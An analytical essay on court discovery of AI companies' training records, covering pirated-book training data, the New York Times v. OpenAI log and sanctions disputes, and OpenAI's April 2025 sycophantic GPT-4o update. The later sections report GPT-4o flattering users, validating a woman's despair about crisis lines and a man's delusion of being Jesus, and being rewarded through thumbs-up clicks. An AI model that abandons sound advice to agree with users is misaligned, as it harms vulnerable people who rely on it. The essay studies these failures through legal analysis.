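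Google was not sanctioned in two other cases. In the August 2024 search ruling, Judge Mehta was taken aback by how far the company had gone to avoid a paper trail, but he imposed no sanction because doing so would not have changed the decision on liability. In April 2025, in the case about Google's advertising technology, Judge Leonie Brinkema wrote that the company's conduct might well deserve sanctions, but she did not need to decide because other evidence was enough to hold Google liable.

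Donato's remedy lets jurors presume that a deleted chat was damaging, but they cannot learn from that presumption whether two engineers discussed a different goal for the ranking system, or why the engineers rejected it.

### Whether discovery makes companies study and write less

There is good evidence that some companies respond to cases like these by putting less in writing. Mehta concluded that Google had trained its employees rather effectively not to create bad evidence. The Chamber of Commerce and NetChoice describe such training as routine and cite a 2023 guide for company lawyers called *Ten Steps to Avoid Creating the Internal Document from Hell*. Their reason for it, a legitimate one, is that one employee's speculation can look like the company's conclusion.

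Fear of leaks also contributes to this caution, and a company would have reason to fear them even if it never expected to be sued. In the July 2023 chat, an Instagram employee named Cristina Foung explained the lawyers' edits as a way to avoid "more facebook files", a reference to the *Wall Street Journal* series based on the documents Frances Haugen leaked in 2021.

The evidence that companies also do less research is weaker. Meta dropped the audit and ended Mercury before the social media suits began in 2022, so discovery in those suits cannot have caused either decision. The District of Columbia's third document is more relevant, because it concerns lawyers who wanted to block or redesign research while lawsuits were pending. But Meta kept studying its users. The publication After Babel found references to 31 internal studies from between 2018 and 2024. In January 2024 Meta also agreed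 to share some data with selected academics for well-being research, in a pilot announced by the Center for Open Science (2024).

Those 31 studies are only the ones that leaks and lawsuits made public, and nobody knows how many Meta would have run without the threat of litigation. Yearly counts of research projects and staff would give a better answer, especially if someone compared companies that had been sued with similar companies that had not.

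The law gives companies reasons both to study harm and to avoid studying it. The Los Angeles jury found that Meta and YouTube knew of a danger, and internal research is an obvious way to prove that. But negligence law can also hold a company responsible for a danger it should have known about, so ignorance is not a complete defence.

A company can avoid recording its reasons more easily than its settings. Engineers can agree on a ranking weight in a meeting and never write down why, but the system cannot run unless the weight is in its code or configuration. If the company keeps old versions, a court may be able to recover the weight even after everyone involved has forgotten the reason for it.

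## Copyright suits and the training records of AI companies

Authors, newspapers and music publishers have probably obtained more training records from AI companies than any other plaintiffs. Their claims are about copying, so their lawyers ask which texts a company used and how often its models repeat them. The records made public are therefore mostly about choices of data and contain very little about reward signals. They are still the best evidence so far of how AI developers respond when a court asks how they trained a model.

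### Who approved the pirated books

Documents from two suits in San Francisco link decisions about training data to particular managers. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, a group of authors learned that Meta had trained its Llama models on books from LibGen, an online library of pirated copies. In an internal email made public in early 2025, Sony Theakanath, a product director, told Joelle Pineau, then head of Meta's AI research, that the generative AI team had approval to use LibGen for Llama 3 after an escalation to "MZ". Theakanath considered the books essential for matching the best models on benchmarks, and had heard that competitors used them. The approval came with conditions that engineers would remove files clearly marked as pirated and that Meta would not disclose that it had used LibGen.

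So a single email records the choice, the reason for it, the approval and the terms. The evidence for the approval is the weakest, because "MZ" presumably means Mark Zuckerberg, who testified that he had not really heard of LibGen. But Judge Vince Chhabria wrote in his ruling of 25 June 2025 that Meta decided to use the books after an escalation to Zuckerberg. He also wrote that Meta's head of generative AI had discussed spending up to $100 million on licences, so we know that licensing was the alternative.

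Judge William Alsup's ruling in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, issued two days earlier, gives an equally specific account of how Anthropic acquired books. Ben Mann, a co-founder, downloaded a collection of pirated books in early 2021 and at least five million more from LibGen that June. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, called getting books lawfully a "legal/practice/business slog". In 2024 Anthropic hired Tom Turvey, who had worked on Google's book-scanning project, and then bought and scanned millions of printed books.

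Lawyers had a financial reason to look for names. US copyright law allows damages of up to $150,000 per work if the infringement was wilful, five times the ordinary maximum, and an email from a manager who knew the source was pirated is good evidence of wilfulness. Both judges nevertheless accepted that training on the books in their cases was fair use, the doctrine that permits some copying without permission. Alsup refused to extend this to the pirated copies that Anthropic kept in a permanent library. Anthropic then agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion, according to the Associated Press report *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026). The settlement avoided a trial at which Mann or Amodei might have had to explain these choices to a jury.

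### How data can act as a weight

Choosing training data is partly choosing a training objective. Because the first stage of training is next-word prediction, a source that makes up more of the text has more influence on the model. If books are 5% of a collection and the developer trains the model on each book four times but everything else once, books make up 20 of every 115 units of training text, or about 17%.

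A list of files would show only the 5%. To find the 17%, an expert would need the code or configuration that sets how often training draws on each source. The Meta email and Alsup's ruling identify people who wanted the books, but neither gives the books' weight in training.

### Inspecting training data on OpenAI's computers

*The New York Times v. OpenAI and Microsoft*, filed in December 2023, has led to a longer fight over records. Other publishers have since joined. Judge Sidney Stein hears their cases together in Manhattan, and Magistrate Judge Ona Wang decides most discovery disputes.

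In February 2024 the newspaper asked OpenAI for documents about the use of its articles for "training or fine tuning", and for a list of every sample in the training datasets. Fine-tuning is the later training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot. OpenAI offered to let the plaintiffs inspect "pretraining data", which is the text used in the first stage. The difference matters to anyone interested in rewards, because preference data is used in fine-tuning.

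At a hearing that September, OpenAI said it had no tools to search the datasets efficiently. Wang ordered a "sandbox", a tightly controlled setup in a single room in San Francisco, where the plaintiffs' lawyers and experts could search the data on laptops OpenAI supplied. In their later motion for sanctions, News Plaintiffs (2026) complain of nearly a dozen disruptions in the first week. They say OpenAI refused to install some of their software and shut down searches already running.

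In November 2024 OpenAI's engineers also erased the plaintiffs' programs and search results from one of the machines. OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit* instead says that the newspaper asked for a change to the machine's setup, which wiped the folder structure on a temporary drive that the plaintiffs were using incorrectly. OpenAI says no data was lost and the searches only had to be run again. Both accounts could be largely true. The plaintiffs then spent another three months negotiating searches that OpenAI would run itself.

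Companies have reasonable grounds for insisting on this kind of inspection, because training datasets are enormous and a copy in a law firm's office would tempt thieves. But the arrangement gives the defendant's engineers control of the plaintiffs' tools, and someone has to fly to San Francisco to fix a failed search. O'Brien and Noveck report that the Times has spent more than $28 million on suits against AI companies, including a separate one against Perplexity.

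In February 2025 the plaintiffs wrote to OpenAI about datasets they had identified from an internal document and a source code directory for a project called Giraffe.

### From 120 million conversations to 20 million

The training data could show what OpenAI had copied, but to learn how often ChatGPT repeated news articles, the plaintiffs wanted its logs, which record users' prompts and the model's answers. According to OpenAI, they demanded 1.4 billion conversations in May 2025. They later asked for a sample of 120 million from December 2022 to November 2024, and OpenAI argued that the cost of preparing the data rose with every record. The plaintiffs accepted OpenAI's proposal of 20 million as a first step and reserved the right to ask for more.

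By then the two sides were already fighting over deletion. On 13 May 2025, Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise delete. OpenAI replied that it was keeping tens of billions of conversations anyway, so losing a small number could not matter much, an argument Wang recounts in *In re Open AI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig* (2025). The order also covered chats that users had chosen to delete. OpenAI publicly fought the order as an invasion of privacy and says it eventually restored users' control over their chats.

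After agreeing on the size of the sample, OpenAI declined to hand over all of it. In a letter of 14 November 2025, OpenAI (2025) proposed to search the sample and produce only the relevant conversations. Ten days later, in an objection to Stein, OpenAI (2025) said that more than 99.99% of the chats were unrelated to the case and that the plaintiffs had conceded this. Wang rejected the claim that they had. Even on OpenAI's figure, up to 2,000 of the 20 million conversations could be relevant, and the plaintiffs would have had to trust OpenAI's search to find them. News Plaintiffs (2025) called OpenAI's privacy concern "simply a pretext".

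The privacy concern was real. OpenAI planned to remove names and other identifying details, but a person who describes an illness, a job and a divorce in one conversation may be recognisable without a name. Judge Mehta had the same worry about rare searches in the Google case. Stein was less troubled and upheld Wang's order on 5 January 2026, reasoning that users had voluntarily given their conversations to OpenAI, which kept them in the normal course of its business. He added that OpenAI had cited no case requiring a court to choose the least burdensome form of discovery. By December 2025, OpenAI had also objected to orders that gave the logs to the authors suing alongside the publishers (OpenAI, 2025).

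OpenAI had produced the sample on 15 December, while its objection was pending, with more than 19 billion redactions. Wang calculated at a hearing that this was over a thousand per conversation, called it "mind boggling" and said the data was unusable. The redactions were made by an AI tool to which OpenAI had added further layers. OpenAI produced a version with fewer redactions on 22 January 2026, but the plaintiffs say it still hid some of their own names and web domains, which are obvious search terms for finding copied news.

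### Why missing chats matter more than the sample's size

A random sample of 20 million conversations is large enough for most purposes. If one conversation in 100,000 reproduced a news article, the sample would contain about 200 such conversations, and the estimated rate would have a margin of error of about 14%. With 120 million conversations, the margin would be about 6%.

Losing particular kinds of conversation is a more serious problem. OpenAI had to replace about 5% of the chosen conversations, or roughly one million, because it had deleted them, and another 731,402 because of what it called a processing error. The plaintiffs put the total at 10%, or more than two million, although the two groups add up to roughly 1.7 million.

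Suppose, with invented numbers, that ordinary chats reproduce an article once in 100,000 times, and that the deleted 5% did so ten times as often, perhaps because people who use ChatGPT to get round a paywall are more likely to delete the chat. The original sample would contain about 290 chats that reproduce an article, but the sample with replacements would contain only 200. A sample six times as large would have the same fault. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the deleted chats differed in this way. However, the plaintiffs' expert concluded that the final sample has too few conversations in which ChatGPT fetched web pages to answer a question, and those are the ones most likely to draw on current news.

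### Project Giraffe

Meanwhile, the plaintiffs pursued the lead from the source code. OpenAI chose Vincent Monaco, who had already signed sworn statements about its logs, to testify on the company's behalf in January 2026. Wang found that OpenAI's objections had "impeded, delayed and frustrated" the questioning and that Monaco had been inadequately prepared, and ordered a second deposition.

Project Giraffe was an effort to study and block regurgitation, in which a model reproduces training text almost word for word. It began in 2022, before ChatGPT was released. According to the plaintiffs, by June 2023 its staff had collected 78 million ChatGPT conversations and removed identifying details from them. They had also built tools to find the newspaper's articles in training data and to test how readily models repeated them. If so, before the Times sued, OpenAI already had a usable set of logs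 almost four times the size of the agreed sample.

On 9 March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million logs from before it had a filter against regurgitation, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). That total matches the 78 million plus a second set of 10 million. In May, OpenAI told the plaintiffs that the larger set had been available for inspection since April 2025, on the machine that held the training data. This is awkward for both sides, because OpenAI had argued for months that producing those logs would be burdensome, and the plaintiffs had apparently had access to them for a year.

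### The sanctions motion

On 9 July 2026 the news plaintiffs asked for sanctions, alleging that OpenAI had hidden its search tools for two years and deleted billions of conversations after the suit began. They want the court to treat it as established that ChatGPT's logs contain "substantial and systematic" regurgitation, to stop OpenAI from arguing otherwise or relying on the sample of 20 million conversations, and to tell the jury about these findings. They also want OpenAI to pay their costs.

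The claim about hidden tools depends on exactly what OpenAI denied. Monaco's declaration of May 2025 said that the company had no mechanism for searching "a large dataset of output logs" for specific content, and that building one would be costly. *OpenAI приховував докази в судовому процесі щодо авторських прав ChatGPT* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, describes one of the Giraffe tools as a "Bloom" filter. If that is meant literally, the tool uses a compact table to check very quickly whether a phrase is on a stored list, with occasional false alarms. Such a tool can check answers as ChatGPT writes them without being able to search years of compressed chats, so OpenAI could have been right about its archive. The declaration is harder to defend if the company had already searched tens of millions of prepared conversations, because that is a large dataset by any ordinary standard.

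The testimony that would settle this is not public. The deposition was largely redacted in the court file, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) notes, and redactions cut off several of the motion's key sentences. Wang's findings about the first deposition and the unusable redactions are much firmer evidence than the plaintiffs' description of the second deposition.

OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, called the accusations blatantly false and said the Times was trying to invade people's privacy because its case was weakening, according to Сизов. In August the company told the court that the plaintiffs wanted to "rewrite history" and were attempting an "end run around proving their case". MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’* (2026) reports that OpenAI cited the hundreds of hours and millions of dollars it had spent on discovery. OpenAI described the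 disputed conduct as routine in heavily litigated cases, according to Mealey's *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs’ Discovery Sanctions Motion* (2026). OpenAI also accuses the Times of deleting evidence of the newspaper's own use of OpenAI's models.

Wang had put off an earlier request for sanctions in March. After the July motion, she told the parties to propose a briefing schedule, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *OpenAI faces discovery sanctions motion by New York Times* (2026). She does not appear to have ruled by early December. Under Rule 37(b), she could punish a breach of her May 2025 order without finding that OpenAI meant to deprive anyone of evidence, but she would need that finding to instruct jurors about the deleted chats under Rule 37(e). OpenAI has a plausible innocent explanation for at least some of the deletions, since users had deleted many of the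 chats or asked it not to keep them.

### Messages about replacing publishers

In September 2026 the court unsealed a memorandum that quotes internal messages from both defendants. Nick Turley, OpenAI's head of ChatGPT, wrote that publishers faced an "existential threat" from AI products that were already "largely substitutive" and would become more so as they improved. Brent Hecht, a director of applied science at Microsoft, described the alleged copying as "an astonishing theft of unprecedented proportions". *OpenAI’s Head of ChatGPT Warned Publishers Faced an ‘Existential Threat’* (Katz, 2026) reports both remarks. Hecht also called it perhaps the "largest theft of labor in human history" (Dent, 2026, *Microsoft executive called OpenAI's web scraping the 'largest theft of labor'*).

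Turley's message is the more useful of the two because Turley ran the product. It shows that a senior manager expected ChatGPT to replace publishers' sites, and to do so more as its quality improved. Hecht's is a moral judgement by someone at another company, and the published extracts do not suggest that Hecht decided what OpenAI copied. *Unsealed OpenAI emails bolster NYT copyright case* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, acknowledged in testimony that chatbots can give people information without them visiting the source. In the same material, executives put the money to be made from AI models at "gazillions".

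Alan Chapell, a privacy consultant, thinks Turley's admission "likely eviscerates" the fair use defence. A lawyer called the documents damaging but not decisive, since courts have still treated some AI training as transformative. The second view seems more accurate. A forecast that a product will replace something is evidence about the market, which matters to fair use, but the judge must also weigh the purpose of the copying.

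Turley predicted substitution in his message, but nothing in the published extracts shows that OpenAI rewarded the model for it. An executive's email about time spent on Instagram has the same limit as evidence of a training objective. Instructions telling raters to prefer a complete answer over a link to the article would come much closer to showing that OpenAI rewarded substitution.

Wang's March order may produce more about OpenAI's reasoning, because it also requires the company to hand over parts of its president Greg Brockman's journal. Both sides have asked Stein to decide the fair use question without a trial. Rijo (2026) reported on 2 November, in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, that the ruling was still pending and that 10.8 million works were at issue.

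### Fine-tuning data and reward models

None of the courts in these four cases appears to have ordered or refused to order production of rater instructions or a reward model. The news plaintiffs say their request for sanctions followed at least fourteen motions and eleven hearings, and the disputes they describe concern pretraining data, logs and tests for regurgitation. In one dispute over those tests, Wang declined to make OpenAI produce or list evaluations it had run after the suits began, but she left the plaintiffs free to ask again.

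In *Concord v. Anthropic*, a suit by music publishers over song lyrics, Anthropic offered to produce five million pairs of prompts and answers without filtering them for relevance. OpenAI pointed out that Magistrate Judge Susan van Keulen therefore never had to decide whether a court could compel unfiltered production. Wang still relied on the offer when she ordered OpenAI to produce its 20 million chat logs.

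Concord also offers rare evidence about fine-tuning. Anthropic complained that the publishers had provoked the infringement by asking Claude for lyrics. The publishers replied in a 2024 brief that Anthropic had trained its models on prompts such as a request for the lyrics to "American Pie". If they are right, the prompt suggests that Anthropic expected such requests. It does not show whether Anthropic trained the model to provide the lyrics or to refuse, since teaching a refusal would also have required a training example.

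Copyright law explains why these suits rarely reveal how training objectives are chosen. A plaintiff has to prove ownership of a work and that the defendant copied it. The fair use defence depends mainly on the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, how much the defendant took and the effect on the market. Datasets and download records are directly relevant to copying, logs to what the model outputs, and business messages to purpose and market effect. A request for the weight that a reward model gives to politeness would fail Rule 26's relevance test.

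A lawyer could make a stronger case for a narrower request. If OpenAI had penalised long quotations in training, the size of the penalty would bear on how seriously the company took regurgitation. The publishers could also argue that rater instructions about links and summaries are relevant to whether ChatGPT substitutes for their articles. They have had little need to make such arguments, because a log in which ChatGPT reproduces an article proves the copying even if no one knows which reward led to it. The reason for the model's answer matters much more in the suits over harm to ChatGPT's users.

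## The ChatGPT flattery update and the lawsuits and subpoenas that followed

In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, that flattered users and agreed with them far too readily. OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days, and on 2 May it published an explanation in which it named a new reward signal as a probable cause. This is the clearest public case of a changed reward signal affecting a widely used chatbot. But OpenAI was explaining its own mistake a week after the event, and it did not disclose how much weight each reward signal had.

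### The added reward signal

For each update to GPT-4o, OpenAI tested many small changes to the training separately, then combined them into one model and evaluated it for release. The changes combined in the April update had each looked beneficial alone. They affected how training used user feedback, how ChatGPT remembered earlier conversations, and how recent its data was.

The change to feedback added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. This signal is useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer the more agreeable answer. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Adding a signal can do this even if the weight on the primary signal stays the same, because the primary signal then makes up a smaller share of the total. OpenAI did not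 explain what the primary signal measured or how much influence it lost.

Clicks also differ from paid raters' comparisons because a rater has to choose between two answers, while a user usually sees one and can ignore the buttons. Someone whose bad business idea ChatGPT has just praised may click thumbs-up immediately, and is unlikely to come back and change the rating when the business fails. OpenAI gave a similar explanation in its first post on the problem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, on 29 April, writing that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

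The two posts leave it unclear when OpenAI began training on users' reactions. The first describes thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as a signal OpenAI uses to teach its models in general, but the second calls the signal an addition. A *Wall Street Journal* article, excerpted by the blogger ziyunli in *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google*, suggests the practice was older. People involved in the training told the newspaper that GPT-4o had learned from head-to-head comparisons ChatGPT showed users millions of times a day. They called the method LUPO, for "local user preference optimization".

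According to the *Journal*, early versions of GPT-4o that relied heavily on such signals did not do much better on internal tests of science or reasoning. Engineers kept using the signals in later updates because users liked the results, although some employees had warned that overusing them could make the model unsafe. If the *Journal*'s account is right, OpenAI added the April signal to a model it had already trained to please users, and records about only the thumbs-up clicks would not show the earlier decisions.

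### Why OpenAI released it

The combined model did well on OpenAI's automatic tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, even though the Model Spec, the company's published rules for model behaviour, discouraged it. OpenAI researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the release process. The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered harm by malicious users, while a flattering model endangers people who use it in good faith.

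OpenAI had to decide whether a few employees' negative impressions justified holding back a model with good test results. It released the model because users in the test had responded well, a decision it later called "the wrong call". The users' responses were poor evidence that the model was sound, because the test counted thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks and OpenAI had just trained the model to get more thumbs-up and fewer thumbs-down. A model that had learned to do this through flattery would have looked like an improvement. Google's search testing has a similar weakness, since Google uses raters' scores both to train a ranking model and to measure the results.

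By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives in every conversation. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. The company promised to add tests for sycophancy and to block future releases over behaviour problems, even when the only evidence was testers' judgement.

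### Return visits and the choice of version HH

Journalists have reported a second way that users' reactions shaped the update. For the *New York Times* investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, some of them anonymously. According to their article, engineers made many versions of the April update, each with a slightly different training recipe. OpenAI chose a handful with the best scores for intelligence and safety and tried those on users. Four employees said users preferred the answers from one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

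Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in an interview that in early 2023 the company began tracking how often people used the chatbot, and that this was controversial among colleagues who cared more about research. By April 2025, the rate at which people returned each day or week had become an important measure of success.

On this account, the rate at which users returned influenced which finished version of the model OpenAI chose, which fits the company's description of its user tests. A lawyer who requested only records of reward signals could therefore miss the return rate.

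The *Times* account also seems to conflict with OpenAI's. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy. Three employees told the newspaper that Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, had found HH too eager to validate users and had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy, which the newspaper dates to before the release. Both accounts could be accurate if the channel was informal and the word never appeared in the test reports. The dates and text of the messages would show how specific the warning was, which matters to a plaintiff who has to prove what the company knew.

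OpenAI replaced HH with GG, a late-March version that it described as more balanced. But its chief executive, Sam Altman, had written that "the last couple of" updates made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI did not want to go back further because GG was better at mathematics, science and coding. If so, the company accepted some flattery to keep those gains, and no public record shows how it weighed the two.

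In October 2025, Turley declared a "Code Orange" over competition and told employees that the newer, safer model was not connecting with users. The message linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users 5% by the end of the year, according to four employees with access to OpenAI's Slack. Like Mark Zuckerberg's 2015 email about time spent, the memo apparently sets a number and a deadline. But the evidence for the memo is weaker because the public has only the newspaper's description of it. The target also concerns the number of users rather than the time they spend, and the company could have pursued it through advertising or better search as well as training.

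OpenAI calls its aim "healthy engagement". Its spokesperson, Hannah Wong, said that a user's return "shows ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to". Zuckerberg made almost the same argument about time on Instagram, and it has the same weakness, since people also return to things they are struggling to give up. In a month-long study of 981 people that OpenAI ran with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, those who used ChatGPT the most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. The study does not show that heavy use caused those outcomes, because lonely people may also talk to a chatbot more, but it was still a reason to be cautious about treating daily return as a sign of success.

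### Raine, Carrier and Lines

The parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide on 11 April 2025, sued OpenAI that August for wrongful death, negligence and a defective product. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, ChatGPT had sometimes suggested a crisis line but also discouraged him from telling his family about his intentions. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports the Raines' allegation that OpenAI blocked requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use the same technology in conversations about self-harm.

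Kristie Carrier sued on 11 June 2026 over the death of her daughter Alice, a 24-year-old web developer in Montreal. *Carrier v. OpenAI Foundation*, a complaint written for her by the advocacy group Tech Justice Law and two law firms, alleges that OpenAI designed GPT-4o to be sycophantic and to keep users engaged. In March 2024, when Alice asked about suicidal thoughts, an earlier model recommended a helpline, therapy and people she trusted. In July 2025, GPT-4o also suggested a crisis line, but when she objected that such lines were useless, it agreed that calling one could "feel downright dangerous" and said it would not press her. This closely fits the definition of sycophancy, because the model abandoned good advice to agree with the user.

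Michael Lines, a 34-year-old Californian with bipolar disorder, survived a suicide attempt on 28 March 2025. He sued on 1 July 2026, according to Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*. Lines had told GPT-4o that he believed he was Jesus Christ but worried he was "just in a crazy delusion". In Tech Justice Law's *Lines v. OpenAI Foundation*, his lawyers quote the model as replying that "doubt is part of the journey" and suggesting that he might have a divine calling.

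None of these three people was harmed while the April update was in use. Raine and Lines had been using earlier versions, and Alice Carrier died on 2 July, more than two months after the rollback. Her lawyers mention the update, but the reply they use to illustrate the model's growing deference is from 21 April, three days before the rollout began. OpenAI's admission therefore helps the plaintiffs mainly as evidence that its training could produce sycophancy and that its tests could miss it. To prove that a reward signal contributed to these injuries, the plaintiffs will need records about GG and the versions around it, which OpenAI has explained much less fully than the April update.

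### Evidence behind the design claims

Carrier and Lines make largely the same claims about how OpenAI built GPT-4o. Their complaints cite the following evidence.

| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o validated a user's despair or delusions | The user's own chat logs |
| GPT-4o's answers were "overly supportive but disingenuous" | OpenAI's public post of 29 April 2025 |
| OpenAI cut months of safety testing to one week | Press reports, partly from unnamed sources |
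| Altman launched GPT-4 Turbo without review by a safety board | Press reports of testimony in *Musk v. Altman* |
| Hundreds of thousands of users a week show possible signs of psychosis or mania (*Lines* only) | OpenAI's public post of October 2025 |
| OpenAI designed GPT-4o to make sessions longer | Inference from its features and replies |

None of this evidence is a document OpenAI produced in the suits over harm. The closest is the testimony from *Musk v. Altman*, a separate case in which Elon Musk challenged OpenAI's change to a for-profit structure. Witnesses there testified about how seriously Altman took safety reviews, which may help prove negligence. The testimony the two complaints quote is not about reward signals.

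The last claim in the table is the most important for a case about training objectives, and it has the weakest support. The lawyers point out that GPT-4o often ended its replies with a question or an offer to keep talking. OpenAI might have rewarded long sessions, but the habit could also have arisen without anyone choosing session length as a goal, if raters preferred answers that offered further help. The lawyers also cite Altman's admiration for *Her*, a film about a man who falls in love with an AI system. That is some evidence that OpenAI wanted a humanlike product, but little evidence of how it trained one. The *Times* report supports a different claim, that OpenAI favoured a version people came back to daily, which they could do without having long sessions.

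Two of the numbers in *Lines* are unreliable. OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. With 800 million users, that would be 560,000 people, but the complaint puts it at about 800,000. The plaintiff's lawyers also cite OpenAI's finding that models released after his suicide attempt met its standards in only 27% of "challenging" mental health conversations, and conclude that GPT-4o probably failed in about 73% of critical ones. But OpenAI tested other models on conversations chosen for their difficulty, so the result does not give GPT-4o's failure rate in ordinary use.

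Product liability law makes training records relevant in a way that copyright law rarely does. In California, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or if the design's risks outweigh its benefits. The plaintiffs in both cases argue that OpenAI could have built a safer product. If the *Times* is right about the April update, OpenAI regularly had several finished versions to compare. Test results for the versions it rejected before March could show whether a less flattering version was available, and how much accuracy or how many return visits OpenAI would have lost by choosing it.

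Section 1714.46(b) of California's Civil Code, which both complaints cite, also bars a company that developed an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. OpenAI can still dispute that its design was defective or that the design led to a particular death.

### OpenAI's defence

In its November 2025 answer to the Raines, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused Adam's death. It said the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had broken the terms of use by getting around ChatGPT's safeguards. The chats in *Carrier* lend some support to this kind of defence, because GPT-4o gave Alice a crisis number and at one point refused to help her die. A jury would have to weigh those replies against the ones in which it agreed with her.

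After the Raines sued, OpenAI also acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations. That admission is damaging to the product, but it gives OpenAI an alternative to the plaintiffs' theory about engagement. A model could stop recommending help because it handles long chats badly, even if its reward signals were well chosen. Experts could test this by giving the same messages to different saved versions of GPT-4o, in short and long conversations. They would need OpenAI's cooperation or a court order.

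The company says it has since improved its models. GPT-5, released in August 2025, was less validating, and outside researchers who compared it with GPT-4o found it safer. After a change in October 2025, GPT-4o declined to speak to Lines as God. His lawyers argue this proves that OpenAI could have protected him all along, but it proves only that OpenAI could do so by October.

Some users begged Altman not to retire GPT-4o in early 2026, and OpenAI said it had taken their liking for the model's "conversational style and warmth" into account in later models, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI can cite that attachment as a benefit of the design, and the plaintiffs as evidence of dependence.

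The plaintiffs' strongest argument that OpenAI knew about the problem may be that others had already found it. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes a 2023 Anthropic study in which models trained to predict human preferences often favoured well-written sycophantic answers over more accurate ones. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, told the *Times* that training chatbots to keep people coming back had posed risks, and that some harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". The plaintiffs would need records to support that statement, because an employee's concern in 2020 about companion apps does not show what the people who trained GPT-4o knew in 2025.

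### Where the private cases stand

On 30 January 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy ordered that the California state suits over GPT-4o, including the Raines', be coordinated. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) counts 13 cases, and MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) counts 12. Coordination puts the cases before one judge in San Francisco, but it also delayed them, because Murphy paused proceedings until a trial judge took over.

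That judge, Ethan Schulman, was still organising the plaintiffs' side in August. He appointed four lead lawyers, a liaison and a six-member steering committee, and warned them to avoid "undue disagreement or delay", according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). Courts usually make these appointments before the main exchange of documents. Tech Justice Law filed four more suits on 14 October and expects them to join the others.

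A federal case about a man who killed his mother and then himself, deaths in which ChatGPT allegedly played a role, may move separately. In April 2026, Judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss or pause it in favour of the state proceedings, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). Federal discovery rules apply to the case, so OpenAI could have to answer similar requests under both federal and state rules.

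### The multistate subpoena

On 12 June 2026, without waiting for those cases, New York's attorney general served OpenAI with a subpoena on behalf of a group of states. Méndez and Seetharaman (2026) report in *OpenAI under investigation by group of state attorneys general, source says* that the subpoena requested documents on user engagement and retention, advertising, health data, minors and older people, deep learning models, and internal policies. Their description comes from an unnamed source because the states had not announced the investigation. The attorney general also asked about sycophancy by name, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited in Ynet's *IPO-bound OpenAI hit with new probe over ChatGPT safety practices*.

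Records on sycophancy and retention together are unusually well suited to finding out how OpenAI chose its training objectives. The sycophancy records should include the April reward signal and any tests that OpenAI added afterwards. The retention records should show whether return visits influenced the choice of HH or other versions. An investigator with both could check whether the same managers saw a model's usage figures and its sycophancy results before approving it.

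In December 2025, a coalition of attorneys general had already asked AI companies by letter to keep decisions about model safety separate from revenue optimisation. The coalition also asked for policies on "delusional or overly agreeable" chatbot behaviour, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Attorneys general press AI companies over chatbot safety lapses*. OpenAI said then that it shared the officials' concerns. Unlike a subpoena, such a letter can only request changes and meetings.

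OpenAI promised to respond "constructively" to the June subpoena. It also said that ChatGPT now directs people in difficulty to real-world help and that the company has built age prediction and parental tools (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm*). A dozen attorneys general did not answer the Associated Press's questions about the investigation, so the public cannot tell which records OpenAI has supplied.

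### Florida and eight other states

On 1 June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI, and it also named Altman personally. In *Office of the Attorney General v. OpenAI Global, LLC* (2026), the state claims personal knowledge of the defendants' public statements and makes its other allegations "upon information and belief", a standard legal phrase for things a party believes but cannot yet prove. Those other allegations include that Altman personally chose which ChatGPT features went into production.

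Florida's complaint quotes diary entries by Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, about turning OpenAI into a for-profit company. The private diary became public through Musk's lawsuit. Florida's use of it shows that records from one case can help a plaintiff in another, but the quoted entries contain nothing about how OpenAI trained ChatGPT. The complaint describes that training only in general terms, as supervised learning and reinforcement from human trainers.

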